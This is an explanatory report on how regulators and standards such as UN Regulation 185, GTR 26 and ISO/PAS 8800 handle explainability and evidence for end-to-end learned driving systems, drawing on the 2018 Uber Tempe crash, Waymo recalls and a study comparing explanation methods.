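Many automated cars have separate software modules that detect objects, predict their movements and plan a path. When such a car brakes unnecessarily, engineers may find in the log that the detector reported a shadow as a pedestrian. In an end-to-end driving system, one learned model turns sensor data into driving decisions, and the log may contain no such intermediate record.

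In October 2026 Japan asked the UN group responsible for the regulation to consider whether such systems need provisions of their own. Its paper, according to GlobalAutoRegs, acknowledges the attractions of the design: it can respond flexibly to traffic, and it costs less to deploy because it depends less on detailed maps. But the paper raises three concerns:

- Limited visibility: people can see little of how the model reaches a decision.
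- Poor reproducibility: engineers may struggle to make the model repeat what it did.
- Difficult root-cause analysis: an accident investigator may be unable to say what went wrong.

These concerns are not equally serious. A technology-neutral rule is meant to let an assessor do without a view into the model if other evidence is strong enough. Poor reproducibility is more damaging because it weakens that other evidence. If a car passes a track test and then fails the same test after a slight change in the light, the assessor can learn very little from one pass. The third concern undermines the monitoring that is supposed to make up for the limits of testing. A maker that cannot find the cause of a crash can retrain its model, but it will have trouble showing that it has fixed the underlying fault and not just that one case.

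The maker of an end-to-end driving system might answer that its model can also produce a list of detected objects, or a sentence giving a reason for braking. Such output would help an investigator only if the braking actually depended on the objects or reason given.

Japan suggests that the group first identify the main issues, then discuss them, including possible specific requirements, and only then consider amendments. It does not propose banning the design or prescribing a method of explanation. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of its mandate, the group is expected to work through at least two rounds of amendments to the two texts, with drafts by January 2028 and final proposals by January 2029.

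The Netherlands prefers to regulate the company. In a presentation later the same month, it proposed an AI management system to complement the systems that makers already need for safety, cybersecurity and software updates. The system would cover how a company handles training data, develops and checks its models, controls changes and monitors the results. The Netherlands argues that this would work for any kind of AI and would spare authorities from devising AI tests for each product and re-approving every model update.

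Such audits would catch careless work, for example when a company cannot say which data it used to train the version now on the road. But a well-run company can still train a network that brakes for shadows, and auditors will not find this in its paperwork. The Dutch proposal therefore only partly addresses Japan's concerns. It could require a manufacturer to have a procedure for investigating crashes, but if the car uses an end-to-end model, even a diligent investigation may not find the cause.

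The United Kingdom and its approval authority have begun to examine whether a supplier's driving system could be approved on its own, before a carmaker installs it. This would avoid repeated assessments of the same system in different vehicles. Their paper mentions the risks that one company might withhold information from another and that legal responsibility might become unclear. A carmaker that bought a finished end-to-end model would then have to explain a crash involving software it had neither trained nor examined.

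### What authorities have to go on

WP.29 set up a working group on AI in 2025 because authorities lacked the expertise to assess it. According to the proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *AI* (2025), makers were already presenting vehicles in which AI performed safety-critical functions, but approval authorities and the testing organisations that work for them had no frame of reference for auditing how it was developed. The United Kingdom and Germany suggested that the group review existing standards and research and write a guide to good practice. The European Union's representative insisted that this work should not prevent anyone from drafting binding requirements later. A year later, Sweden's representative supported the group's revised mandate but said that how authorities should assess AI still needed to be clarified.

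According to GlobalAutoRegs, the group's draft text states that safety systems in regulated vehicles do not continue training in the field, and that retraining produces a new version, which needs fresh validation, verification and assessment. This is hard to reconcile with the Dutch wish to avoid re-approving model updates, unless the company may carry out the new assessment itself under an audited procedure. That would be convenient for small corrections but risky for an end-to-end model, because retraining to fix phantom braking could also change how the car responds to cyclists, and no outside assessor would have checked for this.

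The same draft counts rule-based and hybrid systems as AI, so a network with added written rules still falls within the group's scope. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the group has also been drafting a section on risk management, with headings such as traceability and "confidence through multiple sources of evidence". An assessor would still need to know how much evidence of each kind is enough. ISO/PAS 8800, a specification on AI in road vehicles, covers such evidence in more detail.

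Authorities and manufacturers also have a guidance document on the regulation. An early version, GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026), sets the legal text beside explanations and examples in a table. A later version went to WP.29 for its session of 16 to 20 November 2026. The guidance is meant to show what evidence each requirement calls for and to get authorities in different countries to apply the rules in the same way. GlobalAutoRegs' list of its subjects includes the structure of a safety case, test environments and monitoring, but not AI or the explanation of decisions. An assessor judging an end-to-end system will therefore find more help with how to organise the safety argument than with what would make it convincing.

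### China and the United States

China has adopted a stricter national rule. In January 2026 its representative said the rule was based on the UN's draft GTR, with additional and more detailed provisions. China published it as a mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, on 30 July 2026. The standard applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later. It covers Level 3 systems, which need a person ready to take over, and Level 4 systems, which can bring the car to a safe stop without one.

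Some clauses of Regulation 185 describe behaviour in detail. If the person in a Level 3 car does not take over when asked, the car must be capable of changing lanes and should aim to stop at the roadside. It may stop in its own lane if a severe failure makes pulling over unsafe. It must switch on its hazard lights, and the system must stay off until someone restarts the vehicle. A tester can check all this on a track without knowing anything about the software. Such rules suit situations that a regulator can describe in advance. They are less useful against sudden braking on a clear road, where it is obvious what the car should do but hard to find out what triggers the mistake.

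The United States voted for GTR 26 but has not made a safety case compulsory. Federal safety standards must be objective and measurable, so that a maker can determine whether its own vehicle complies. The Alliance argued that a safety case cannot meet this condition because it is a set of documents and not a property of the vehicle. It preferred a separate regulation, under which NHTSA could review documents and conduct audits without having to approve each system before release. The Alliance also feared that a detailed safety case would give evidence to people suing the maker. That evidence would be one of the main benefits of a safety case for an injured person, but a maker may be tempted to leave out its doubts if it expects them to be used against it in court.

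For now, NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance. In a notice of 31 July 2026, it opened a year of public comment on fifteen possible chapters, including one on safety cases and another on verification and validation. None of the proposed chapter titles mentions AI or explanation.

The International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body linked to the OECD, has addressed learned driving systems more directly in *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025). It came from an expert roundtable in Paris on how to regulate AI, with automated vehicles as the case. A general duty on cars to explain specific decisions would go well beyond the Chinese clauses on stopping and the American list of chapters.

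### Can anyone test behaviour enough?

The case for technology neutrality is strong, because people on the road care about whether a car hits them, not how its software works. McDermid and colleagues' objection implies that a rule requiring readable software could keep out a safer network. If a regulator wrote a method of explanation into law in 2026, it might be out of date before the first car complied with it. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA, 2026) also supported the draft's preference for performance requirements over prescriptive ones.

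This would take a great deal of testing. Suppose a system causes fatal crashes at an average rate of *r* per mile. The chance that it drives *n* miles without one is about e^(−*rn*). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below *r*, testers need enough miles without a death to bring that chance down to 5%, which gives *n* ≈ 3/*r*. With a benchmark of one death per 100 million miles, roughly the rate for human drivers in the United States, they need 300 million miles. A single death raises this to about 470 million. The system must drive all of those miles on representative roads with the same software. If retraining produces a new version, the maker needs a further argument to count the old miles.

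Supporters of behavioural testing can reply that less serious events are much more frequent, so testing for them takes fewer miles. The European Commission presented research in October 2026 on whether simple measurements could serve as warnings. In a set of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, the distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. This measurement is useful for crashes that follow a visible loss of distance, but it would give no warning when a learned system fails with plenty of room ahead, for example by not recognising a pedestrian.

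Simulation can make up for missing test miles only if it includes the situations that cause the network to make mistakes. The Alliance complained that a duty to cover all "reasonably foreseeable" situations creates "an infinite test space". This complaint is hard to reconcile with its other positions. It wants measurable performance requirements, accepts that nobody can yet measure the human benchmark, and objects to regulating a company's processes because they do not guarantee a minimum level of safety. Until the measurements exist, these positions leave much to the manufacturer's judgement.

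An explanation of one braking decision is too little evidence to show that a car is safe, but it can help engineers choose what to test. If they learn that the network reacts to the shadows of bridges when the sun is low, they can test it at hundreds of bridges and at different hours of the day, instead of driving at random and waiting for the problem to recur. In a safety case, this knowledge supports the claim that the manufacturer has chosen the right scenarios, which is the part of the argument that mileage alone supports least.

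The UN texts already require audits and a safety argument in addition to safe behaviour, so a technology-neutral rule can also set requirements for what the maker knows. The texts could reasonably also require makers to reproduce a serious event from recorded data and identify its cause well enough to show that the correction works. This requirement would apply equally to separate modules, hybrid designs and end-to-end models, and it would address the two more serious of Japan's concerns without prescribing a method. Makers of end-to-end models would probably find it hardest to meet. Before approval, an authority could test whether makers can meet it by giving them recordings of failures staged on a track and asking them to find the cause.

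## The 2018 Uber crash: explaining a decision after the event

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car controlled by Uber's automated driving system struck and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a lit road, away from any crosswalk. The safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency, was looking down towards her phone. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US federal agency, obtained the car's logs from Uber. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) traces how the software labelled the woman until impact.

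The investigators found no mechanical defect, and the driving system had logged no sensor or computer failure. The crash was therefore a case of functional insufficiency.

### The last six seconds

Radar first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 107 metres away and travelling at 44 mph. The later labels came from lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Response |
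|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
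| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Detects an emergency and holds back braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually |

The safety driver began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph. The car had slowed slightly by then, mostly because it was approaching a planned right turn.

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and a goal that depended on its label. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane normally had the goal of continuing along that lane. An object labelled "other" had no goal, and the software treated it as stationary. Whenever the label changed, the software ignored the earlier positions, so it repeatedly treated a woman walking across the road as a new object. Even when a label lasted long enough for some history to build up, the software used the goal to predict that she would move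 along the lane instead of across it.

Even the right label might not have been enough. The software did not assign pedestrians outside a crosswalk the goal of crossing the road. It could predict such a crossing from their movement, but only while it kept detecting them and labelling them as pedestrians.

Another set of rules governed hard braking. The software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required deceleration above 7 m/s², about three-quarters of what the car could manage on that road, or required braking to build up faster than 5 m/s³. It then held back braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, a delay Uber called action suppression. Uber added this delay because it feared false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The safety driver was supposed to deal with real emergencies, but the car gave her no alert when the delay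 began. After that second, the software braked hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, the car sounded an alert and began to slow gradually, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe.

These limits are explicit, so anyone can check their effect. Based on the logged speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the woman when the emergency began. By a rough calculation, a car that started braking at once, within Uber's limits, would still have hit her at 30 to 35 mph, because braking that builds up at 5 m/s³ takes 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s². Uber later raised the build-up limit to 20 m/s³. With that limit, braking at once would have cut the impact speed to just over 20 mph. Removing the one-second delay would therefore have helped only modestly unless Uber had also let the brakes act faster.

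### Perception, written rules and the company

The investigators could use the logs to separate the mistaken labels from the rules that acted on them, but not to explain why the system chose those labels. At one point the NTSB attributes the missing "pedestrian" label to the lack of a crosswalk. Elsewhere it says the system could identify pedestrians, and describes the crosswalk assumption as a limit on predicting where they would go. The second account fits the design better, but it does not explain the wrong labels. The bicycle may have confused the classifier, or the darkness may have made the camera images less useful, but a log of labels is not enough to determine the cause.

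The investigators could explain the rules much more fully. They could say how the discarded history, the missing goal of crossing and the suppressed braking had each contributed to the crash. Uber then changed all three and simulated the crash with software from September 2018. The new software labelled the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the time of the original impact, began braking more than four seconds before it and avoided her. This is good evidence for the new software as a whole, but it does not show that the new rules alone would have saved her, because the label was also correct this time.

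The NTSB's formal statement of probable cause begins with the safety driver, who failed to monitor the road because her phone distracted her. Records showed that the phone had been streaming a television show throughout the trip. Video from inside the car showed that she looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, including most of the last six seconds. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. The NTSB also blamed Uber's poor safety culture. Further factors it listed were the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

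The evidence against the company was extensive. Uber had no safety division and no formal safety plan. About five months before the crash, it had reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one, although people are very poor at watching for the rare failures of an automated system. Its cameras could have revealed phone use, but supervisors seldom looked at the recordings. Uber had also arranged for Volvo's emergency braking to switch off in automated mode, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated the crash with that braking on, varying the woman's movement in 20 ways. The car avoided her in 17 of the simulations and hit her at below 10 mph in the other three, though Volvo assumed that the sensors worked ideally.

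The NTSB did not include the software's mistakes in the probable cause, except indirectly through Uber's failure to assess risks. It reasoned that a system under development will make mistakes, so safety depends on the layers of protection around it. That is sensible for a test car with a safety driver, but once a company removes the driver, an explanation of a crash has to rely much more on what the software did.

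The rules on crossing and braking were as readable before the crash as after it. Uber trained its safety drivers to expect people to cross away from crosswalks, and its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. Anyone who compared that training with the prediction rules could have noticed the gap, but Uber had no dedicated safety manager to make that comparison. No outside assessor made it either, because Arizona did not require companies to apply for permission to test. Explicit logic made the fault easy to find and correct after the crash, but preventing the death would have required someone to check the rules against the known hazards beforehand, which a safety case is supposed to require of a company.

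### The same crash with an end-to-end model

If an end-to-end model had driven the car, investigators would still have had the speeds, the videos, the phone records and the evidence about Uber's management, and could have reached nearly the same probable cause. But they would have had no record of the changing labels, the predicted paths or when the software detected an emergency, unless the engineers had built the model to produce this information.

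Investigators could instead have run experiments, given the exact version of the model and complete sensor recordings. Engineers can replay the approach, remove the bicycle, move the woman to a crosswalk or brighten the scene, and see when the car brakes. Finding that it brakes for a person alone but not for a person pushing a bicycle would be as useful as any line in Uber's log. Establishing this would take many runs, though, and the altered scenes would have to be realistic. The model would also have to behave the same way when engineers repeat the input, an assumption questioned in Japan's paper on end-to-end systems. Even a clear result might not show whether the model had failed to detect the woman or had detected her and expected her to stay out of the car's path.

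A developer could also add a second model that describes the car's decisions in words. Omeiza and Kunze, in *2.8 Explainability*, guidance for the car industry on the University of York's website, consider such explainer models necessary for end-to-end systems. They want a car to be able to explain what it has perceived, what it plans to do and what it has done. In Tempe, a generated account might have read "slowing for the right turn ahead". Investigators would have learned nothing about the woman from this account, even though it was true. ISO/PAS 8800 is the place to settle whether such written accounts count as safety evidence.

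Omeiza and Kunze also cite a recommendation by Britain's National Physical Laboratory that investigators be able to examine a car's decision-making system after an incident, and that the car store key data from before, during and after it. The new UN rules partly meet the recommendation on storage.

### What a car must record

UN Regulation 185 and GTR 26 each have an annex on the Data Storage System for Automated Driving, a recorder that the car must carry. Chen and Hynd (2025), in *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, say the recorder is for monitoring safety performance and investigating incidents. The annexes list data that the car must record as a time series around a triggering event. Early drafts did not settle whether images were compulsory. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the working group on data recorders agreed in April 2026 to require images from seven seconds before the event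 to seven seconds after it.

If the impact had been the trigger, that window would have covered the whole Tempe sequence, from just before the first radar detection. But the images alone would have been misleading. In the car's forward-facing camera recordings, the woman becomes visible only about two seconds before impact, which makes the crash look almost unavoidable. Investigators who visited the road at the same hour could see much better than the video suggested. In a police test there, an officer driving the car slowly towards a colleague in similar dark clothing could see her from 194 metres away.

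Images cannot show what the software detected either. In February 2026 the European Commission, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom proposed wording on "detected objects" and the precision of recorded data, as listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD* (2026). For a car with separate modules, a time-stamped list of objects and their labels would let an investigator rebuild much of a table like the one for the Tempe crash. The list would not include the rule that discarded the woman's tracking history, so the investigator would still need the design documents or the software to find it.

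Some of the most important evidence in Tempe also lay outside any fourteen-second window. The safety driver had looked down 23 times in the three minutes before the crash, which showed a habit rather than a momentary lapse. A recorder triggered only by a collision would also store nothing when a car does something dangerous without hitting anything, so the choice of triggers matters as much as the length of the window.

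Investigators also need to read and trust what the car has stored. The NTSB could check the car's speed against Volvo's separate recording modules, but the labels and predicted paths came only from Uber, which supplied a playback of the data. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UN group was still planning guidance in May 2026 on what "readily accessible" data means. An authority that needs the maker's software to open the file and the maker's engineers to interpret it is less able to check the maker's account.

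### Causes and remedies in Waymo's recalls

In the United States, companies report safety defects to the regulator NHTSA on a standard recall form. Waymo has filed several of these forms, which show how a company explains a newer system that drives taxis with nobody behind the wheel.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo describes cars that stopped for a school bus and then drove on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. The cars had a feature to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. In August 2025 Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do, which led the system to wrongly classify some cars as blocking the bus, and they moved. Engineers identified the behaviour in October, and by 17 November all 3,067 affected cars had software that prioritised staying stopped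 for a school bus over getting out of its way. Waymo knew of 12 police citations and no collisions.

Waymo's account resembles the Tempe findings. A prediction was wrong, a rule or priority turned it into a dangerous action, and the company changed the priority. But Waymo's account is much harder to check. Waymo left the form's cause field empty and explained the cause in the defect description, without log extracts, test results or any explanation of how its engineers had ruled out other causes.

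NHTSA opened an inquiry into the remedy on 6 November 2026 because most of the reported school bus incidents had happened after the update was complete, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. The stated cause may still be right. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months and the corrected software for nearly a year, so most incidents could fall in the later period even if the monthly rate had dropped sharply. The later incidents may also have other causes. To tell these possibilities apart, NHTSA needs the distance driven, the number of encounters with school buses and a diagnosis of each case.

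Waymo's explanation of a June 2026 recall was less definite. Its cars had driven at speed into freeway construction zones, six times in Phoenix in April and seven times around San Francisco on one day in May. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says the cars gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the zone. The first would be a fault in how the car weighs dangers and the second a fault in perception, so they need different tests. Waymo updated the software to address both, made cars slow down when they may be in such a zone, and increased help from remote staff.

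A company can state this distinction when it has the evidence. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which concerns flooded roads, Waymo reports that the car detected the water and slowed but did not stop. The failure was therefore in the car's response. Waymo kept its cars away from roads at risk of flooding while it worked on a permanent fix.

Treating both possible faults in the construction zones at once was reasonable as an emergency measure, but it left the regulator unable to tell which fault had caused which incident. In November 2026 Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless cars because some had entered closed freeway lanes, and issued another recall because cars had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The June update evidently did not cover every kind of closure. If Waymo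 had been required to assign a cause to each of the 13 earlier incidents and replay those incidents with the new software, NHTSA would have been much more likely to find out in June what the update had missed.

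## ISO/PAS 8800: which explanations count as safety evidence

The UN rules contain little about what evidence a carmaker should collect for a neural network's safety case. The industry's own guidance is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). It covers AI in the safety-related electronics of mass-produced road vehicles other than mopeds, and concentrates on machine learning. A PAS, or Publicly Available Specification, needs less agreement among ISO's members than a full international standard. Using ISO/PAS 8800 is voluntary, but TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company that audits developers against it, thinks the resulting evidence may also matter for type approval and product liability.

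ISO/PAS 8800 treats explainability as a property that can support a safety argument. Its clauses, read strictly, require some evidence that the most popular explanation methods cannot supply. Under a looser reading, ordinary tests and engineering analysis can supply most of the required evidence.

### From triggering condition to hazard

Carmakers use ISO/PAS 8800 alongside the two standards it adapts and extends, ISO 26262 on faults and ISO 21448 on functional insufficiencies. Unlike ISO 21448, it also covers AI that does not need to understand the car's surroundings, such as an engine controller. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies ISO/PAS 8800 to software that estimates the charge left in a battery, and combines it only with ISO 26262 because the estimator has no complex sensors.

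A triggering condition is a circumstance that exposes a weakness in the system. For a detector trained mostly on daylight images, darkness can be one. According to ISO/PAS 8800, the condition "activates a fault or a functional insufficiency" (quoted in Priyadershi, Pitale et al., *Output Type Before Quality*, 2026). The result is an AI error, which can spread through the AI system until the vehicle does something hazardous.

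Suppose a car's pedestrian detector gives lower confidence scores at night, and the planning software waits for a high score before it brakes:

darkness → lower detection confidence → late braking

Here, darkness is the triggering condition, the detector's weakness in poor light is the functional insufficiency, the low score is the error, and the late braking is the hazardous behaviour. Engineers can interrupt this sequence by adding night images to the training data, letting a second sensor compensate for the camera, or making the car drive more slowly after dark.

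ISO leaves the analysis of hazards and risks for the whole vehicle to ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and related standards. ISO/PAS 8800 therefore assumes that somebody has already converted the acceptable risk for the vehicle into an acceptable error rate for the AI component. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises this assumption, arguing that nobody has done the conversion for Level 3 systems. Explaining how a detector works would not provide the missing error rate, because the explanation cannot determine how many pedestrians the detector may acceptably miss.

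### A safety argument without explanation methods

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), written for the British standards body BSI, applies the specification to a network that finds stop signs in camera images. Hawkins starts from a permissible number of missed signs per 1,000 miles, then considers how many images the camera takes as the car approaches and how much distance the car needs to stop. From these he derives a requirement that the network detect a sign, in the right place, in 95% of the images taken within 80 metres of it. Two more requirements limit false detections and errors in the sign's position.

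Hawkins combines these into one score, mean average precision. The network must score at least 0.90 across set ranges of rain, fog, glare, darkness, damage to the sign and objects in front of it. The training data are about 52,000 images from German roads. The developers remove signs that Britain does not use, merge some rare wildlife warnings into one class, and add synthetic images because too few show heavy rain. People who did not develop the network prepare the images for verification. In one test, the chosen network keeps the required score with haze up to half the maximum on the testers' scale.

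Hawkins does not use an explanation method at any step he describes. His example covers only part of the specification and stops before the car goes on the road, so it cannot show that makers never need such a method. It does show how much evidence careful data checks and performance tests can provide. An assessor who reads the haze result learns roughly when the network fails, but would need other evidence to find out why.

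Explainability has a modest place in the specification. According to Priyadershi and colleagues, Annex D treats it as a safety-related property. All the annexes are informative, so they offer guidance but impose no requirements. An ISO draft of August 2024 also listed "attention or saliency maps" among measures that developers can take during training. A saliency map colours the parts of an image that most influenced the output. Developers could use one to notice that a stop-sign detector responds to the pole instead of the sign. Makers of diagnostic software show similar maps to doctors, who use them for a different purpose.

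The main argument for going beyond performance tests comes from Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*. Let *A* mean that an input satisfies the assumptions about where and how the car drives, and *G* that the network's output satisfies its safety guarantee. Ideally *G* would hold for every input that satisfies *A*. Nobody can prove this for a realistic driving task, so engineers set a minimum probability, *AC*, and aim to show that

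P(*G* | *A*) ≥ *AC*.

This probability depends on how often each kind of input occurs on the road, which nobody knows exactly. If a test set contains few half-hidden pedestrians on dark streets, the measured failure rate may be much lower than the real one. Burton therefore wants engineers to understand the causes, types and distribution of errors as well as their number. He notes that finding the causes is harder when nobody can explain the network's results.

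### Why a ranking is not a chain

Priyadershi and colleagues, all at the chip company NVIDIA, argue that explanation methods often produce the wrong kind of output for a safety analysis. They chose methods partly from surveys of current practice, including *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (2024), a review of 84 papers in which SHAP is the most common method.

SHAP ranks the input features by their share in a prediction. It uses a formula from game theory for dividing a payout fairly among players. The method adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one changes the prediction. Suppose a model predicts how long a car will delay braking, and its average prediction is 0.3 seconds. On one dark street, knowing only the detector's confidence raises the prediction to 0.8 seconds. Knowing only that it is dark raises it to 0.7,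 and knowing both gives 0.8. The two shares are:

- Confidence: ½ × [(0.8 − 0.3) + (0.8 − 0.7)] = 0.3 seconds
- Darkness: ½ × [(0.7 − 0.3) + (0.8 − 0.8)] = 0.2 seconds

The shares add up to the 0.5 seconds by which this prediction exceeds the average. Confidence has the largest share, but an engineer can't tell from the shares that darkness lowered the confidence. A second car could have the same ranking if darkness lowered the confidence and, separately, made the planning software misjudge distances. A better detector would fix the late braking in the first car but might do little for the second, so an engineer choosing a repair needs to know which of the two cases applies.

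The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, which Priyadershi and colleagues use to explain the problem:

- **Association:** how late do cars brake when it is dark? In symbols, E[*Y* | *X* = *x*].
- **Intervention:** how late would they brake if engineers made it dark? In symbols, E[*Y* | do(*X* = *x*)].
- **Counterfactual:** would this car have braked in time last night if the street lights had been on?

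Records of ordinary driving show associations directly, but they may mislead about the effects of interventions. For example, roads may be emptier and traffic faster at night, so speed could partly explain a late reaction in the dark. Priyadershi and colleagues place SHAP, saliency maps and written reasons at the level of association and argue that no amount of engineering can move them to a higher level.

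A structural causal model can answer questions at all three levels, if it is correct. It consists of variables, arrows that show which variable affects which, and an equation for each effect. For the first car, with darkness on a scale from 0 to 1, the equations might be:

- confidence = 0.9 − 0.4 × darkness
- delay in seconds = 2 × (0.9 − confidence)

Setting darkness to 1 lowers the confidence to 0.5 and delays braking by 0.8 seconds. At 15 metres per second, the car travels another 12 metres before it brakes. An engineer can also hold confidence at 0.9 while leaving the street dark. The delay disappears, so the model predicts that a better detector would solve the problem. If the model's arrows are wrong, this prediction may be wrong too.

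### Nineteen criteria for six methods

Priyadershi and colleagues drew their criteria from four documents: ISO 26262, ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and AMLAS. Hawkins and others at the University of York wrote AMLAS in 2021 as guidance for building a safety case for a learned component. Its six stages run from scoping to deployment. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), researchers and industry partners applied AMLAS to a learned system that brakes for pedestrians in a simulator.

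Priyadershi and colleagues derived 19 testable criteria from passages that explicitly or implicitly require explanation, and assigned them to seven stages of a system's life. The four criteria for hazard identification require a directed chain of cause and effect, the size of the effect, control for confounding, and a list of triggering conditions. Confounding occurs when something else, such as speed in the example above, influences both the supposed cause and its supposed effect. The four criteria for incident investigation require a method to locate the fault, separate the root cause from its symptoms, classify the trigger as known or unknown, and support updating the safety argument. While the car is driving, the method must be fast enough, detect anomalies, and keep a safety indicator up to date.

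They then scored six methods against every criterion. The examples in this table apply each method to the late braking.

| Method | What it might produce | Satisfies | Partly satisfies | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural causal model | Darkness lowers confidence, which delays braking by 0.8 seconds | 16 | 3 | 0 |
| Causal tracing | A path from the late braking back to its source | 9 | 7 | 3 |
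| Counterfactual explanation | "With the street lights on, the car would have braked in time" | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| SHAP | Confidence first, darkness second | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Written reasoning trace | "Slow down for the pedestrian because she is crossing" | 3 | 9 | 7 |
| GradCAM, a type of saliency map | A coloured patch over part of the image | 2 | 3 | 14 |

The scores depend only on the type of output. A causal model satisfies the criterion for a directed chain because it always contains arrows, even if they point the wrong way. A counterfactual explanation partly satisfies it because it implies one path at a time. SHAP fails because its output is a list, which has no arrows.

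A method gets two points for each criterion it satisfies and one for each it partly satisfies. For each stage, Priyadershi and colleagues subtract the best score among the four non-causal methods from the best score among the two causal ones, and divide by the maximum:

gap = (best causal score − best non-causal score) ÷ (2 × number of criteria)

Hazard identification has four criteria, so the maximum is 8. The structural causal model scores 8 and the best non-causal method, the counterfactual explanation, scores 3. The gap is (8 − 3) ÷ 8, or 62.5%. Priyadershi and colleagues call a stage "causal-necessary" if the gap is at least 30%. Their published totals and ties imply these scores for all seven stages:

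| Stage | Criteria | Best causal score | Best non-causal score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard identification | 4 | 8 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 62.5% |
| Safety requirements | 2 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0 |
| Data management | 3 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 50% |
| Model development | 1 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 | −50% |
| Verification | 2 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0 |
| Monitoring while driving | 3 | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 0 |
| Incident investigation | 4 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 50% |

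By this measure, a causal method is therefore necessary at three of the seven stages. In the two literature surveys that Priyadershi and colleagues consulted, nobody used structural causal models or causal tracing at any stage.

The three verdicts stay the same if any single score changes by one step, such as from "satisfies" to "partly satisfies". But Priyadershi and colleagues did all the scoring themselves, and they plan to have outside raters repeat it. Some of the criteria are also only loosely linked to their source documents. The directed chain requirement is based on ISO/PAS 8800 clauses about analysing an AI system, whereas ISO leaves hazard analysis to other standards, so the requirement may be real but apply at a later stage than hazard analysis. AMLAS is one of the sources for incident investigation, but *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025)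 describes it as mainly concerned with assurance during development.

### What happened on 1,996 driving clips

Priyadershi and colleagues also tried three of the methods on an NVIDIA driving model that produces a planned path and a written reason. They took 1,996 clips of real driving and altered them with seven disturbances at several severities: excess brightness, darkness, random noise, fog, motion blur, rain and a partly blocked sensor. Each clip had one clean and 39 altered versions, for a total of 79,840 cases. They measured how far each disturbance moved the planned path, and repeated the analysis on ten random splits of the clips into training and test sets.

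Each method produced the type of output they had predicted. This was almost inevitable, since SHAP, for example, always returns a ranking. They themselves call this test a sanity check. The content of the explanations is more informative, and it weakens the case for all three methods.

The model to which SHAP was applied accounted for only about 12% of the variation in how far the path moved. SHAP's top feature was a general score for the severity of the disturbance, which does not identify its type. Priyadershi and colleagues looked separately at silent failures, in which the path's endpoint moved by more than a metre while the written reason stayed the same. In 52.9% of the silent failures they could match, the actual disturbance was among SHAP's top five features.

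The structural causal model had to learn its arrows from the data. In all ten repetitions it produced a path from brightness, darkness and noise to the change in the car's route, but never from fog, motion blur, rain or a blocked sensor. When the researchers relaxed the statistical test, a path from fog appeared, but the other three were still missing. The disturbances did affect driving, and Priyadershi and colleagues attribute the missing arrows to a test that is poor at detecting small effects in sparse data. An engineer who took a missing arrow to mean "no effect" could drop rain from the list of triggering conditions.

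A much simpler comparison, between clean and altered clips, detected the effects of all seven disturbances. Priyadershi and colleagues call it correlational, which seems too harsh. They themselves applied the disturbances to the same clips, so the comparison is an experiment that estimates how a disturbance changes the path. It leaves out the steps in between, such as the fall in detection confidence, but it can be used to answer a question at Pearl's level of intervention without a causal graph. Hawkins's haze test can be used in the same way for the stop-sign detector.

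The written reasons were unreliable in a different way. Among the quarter of altered cases in which the path moved furthest, by more than about 15 metres, some part of the written reason changed in only 48.4%. In the rest, the car gave the same reason for a very different path. An unchanged reason is therefore poor evidence that the driving is sound, though a changed one may be a useful warning. Accident investigators should be wary of treating such text as a record of what caused the car's behaviour.

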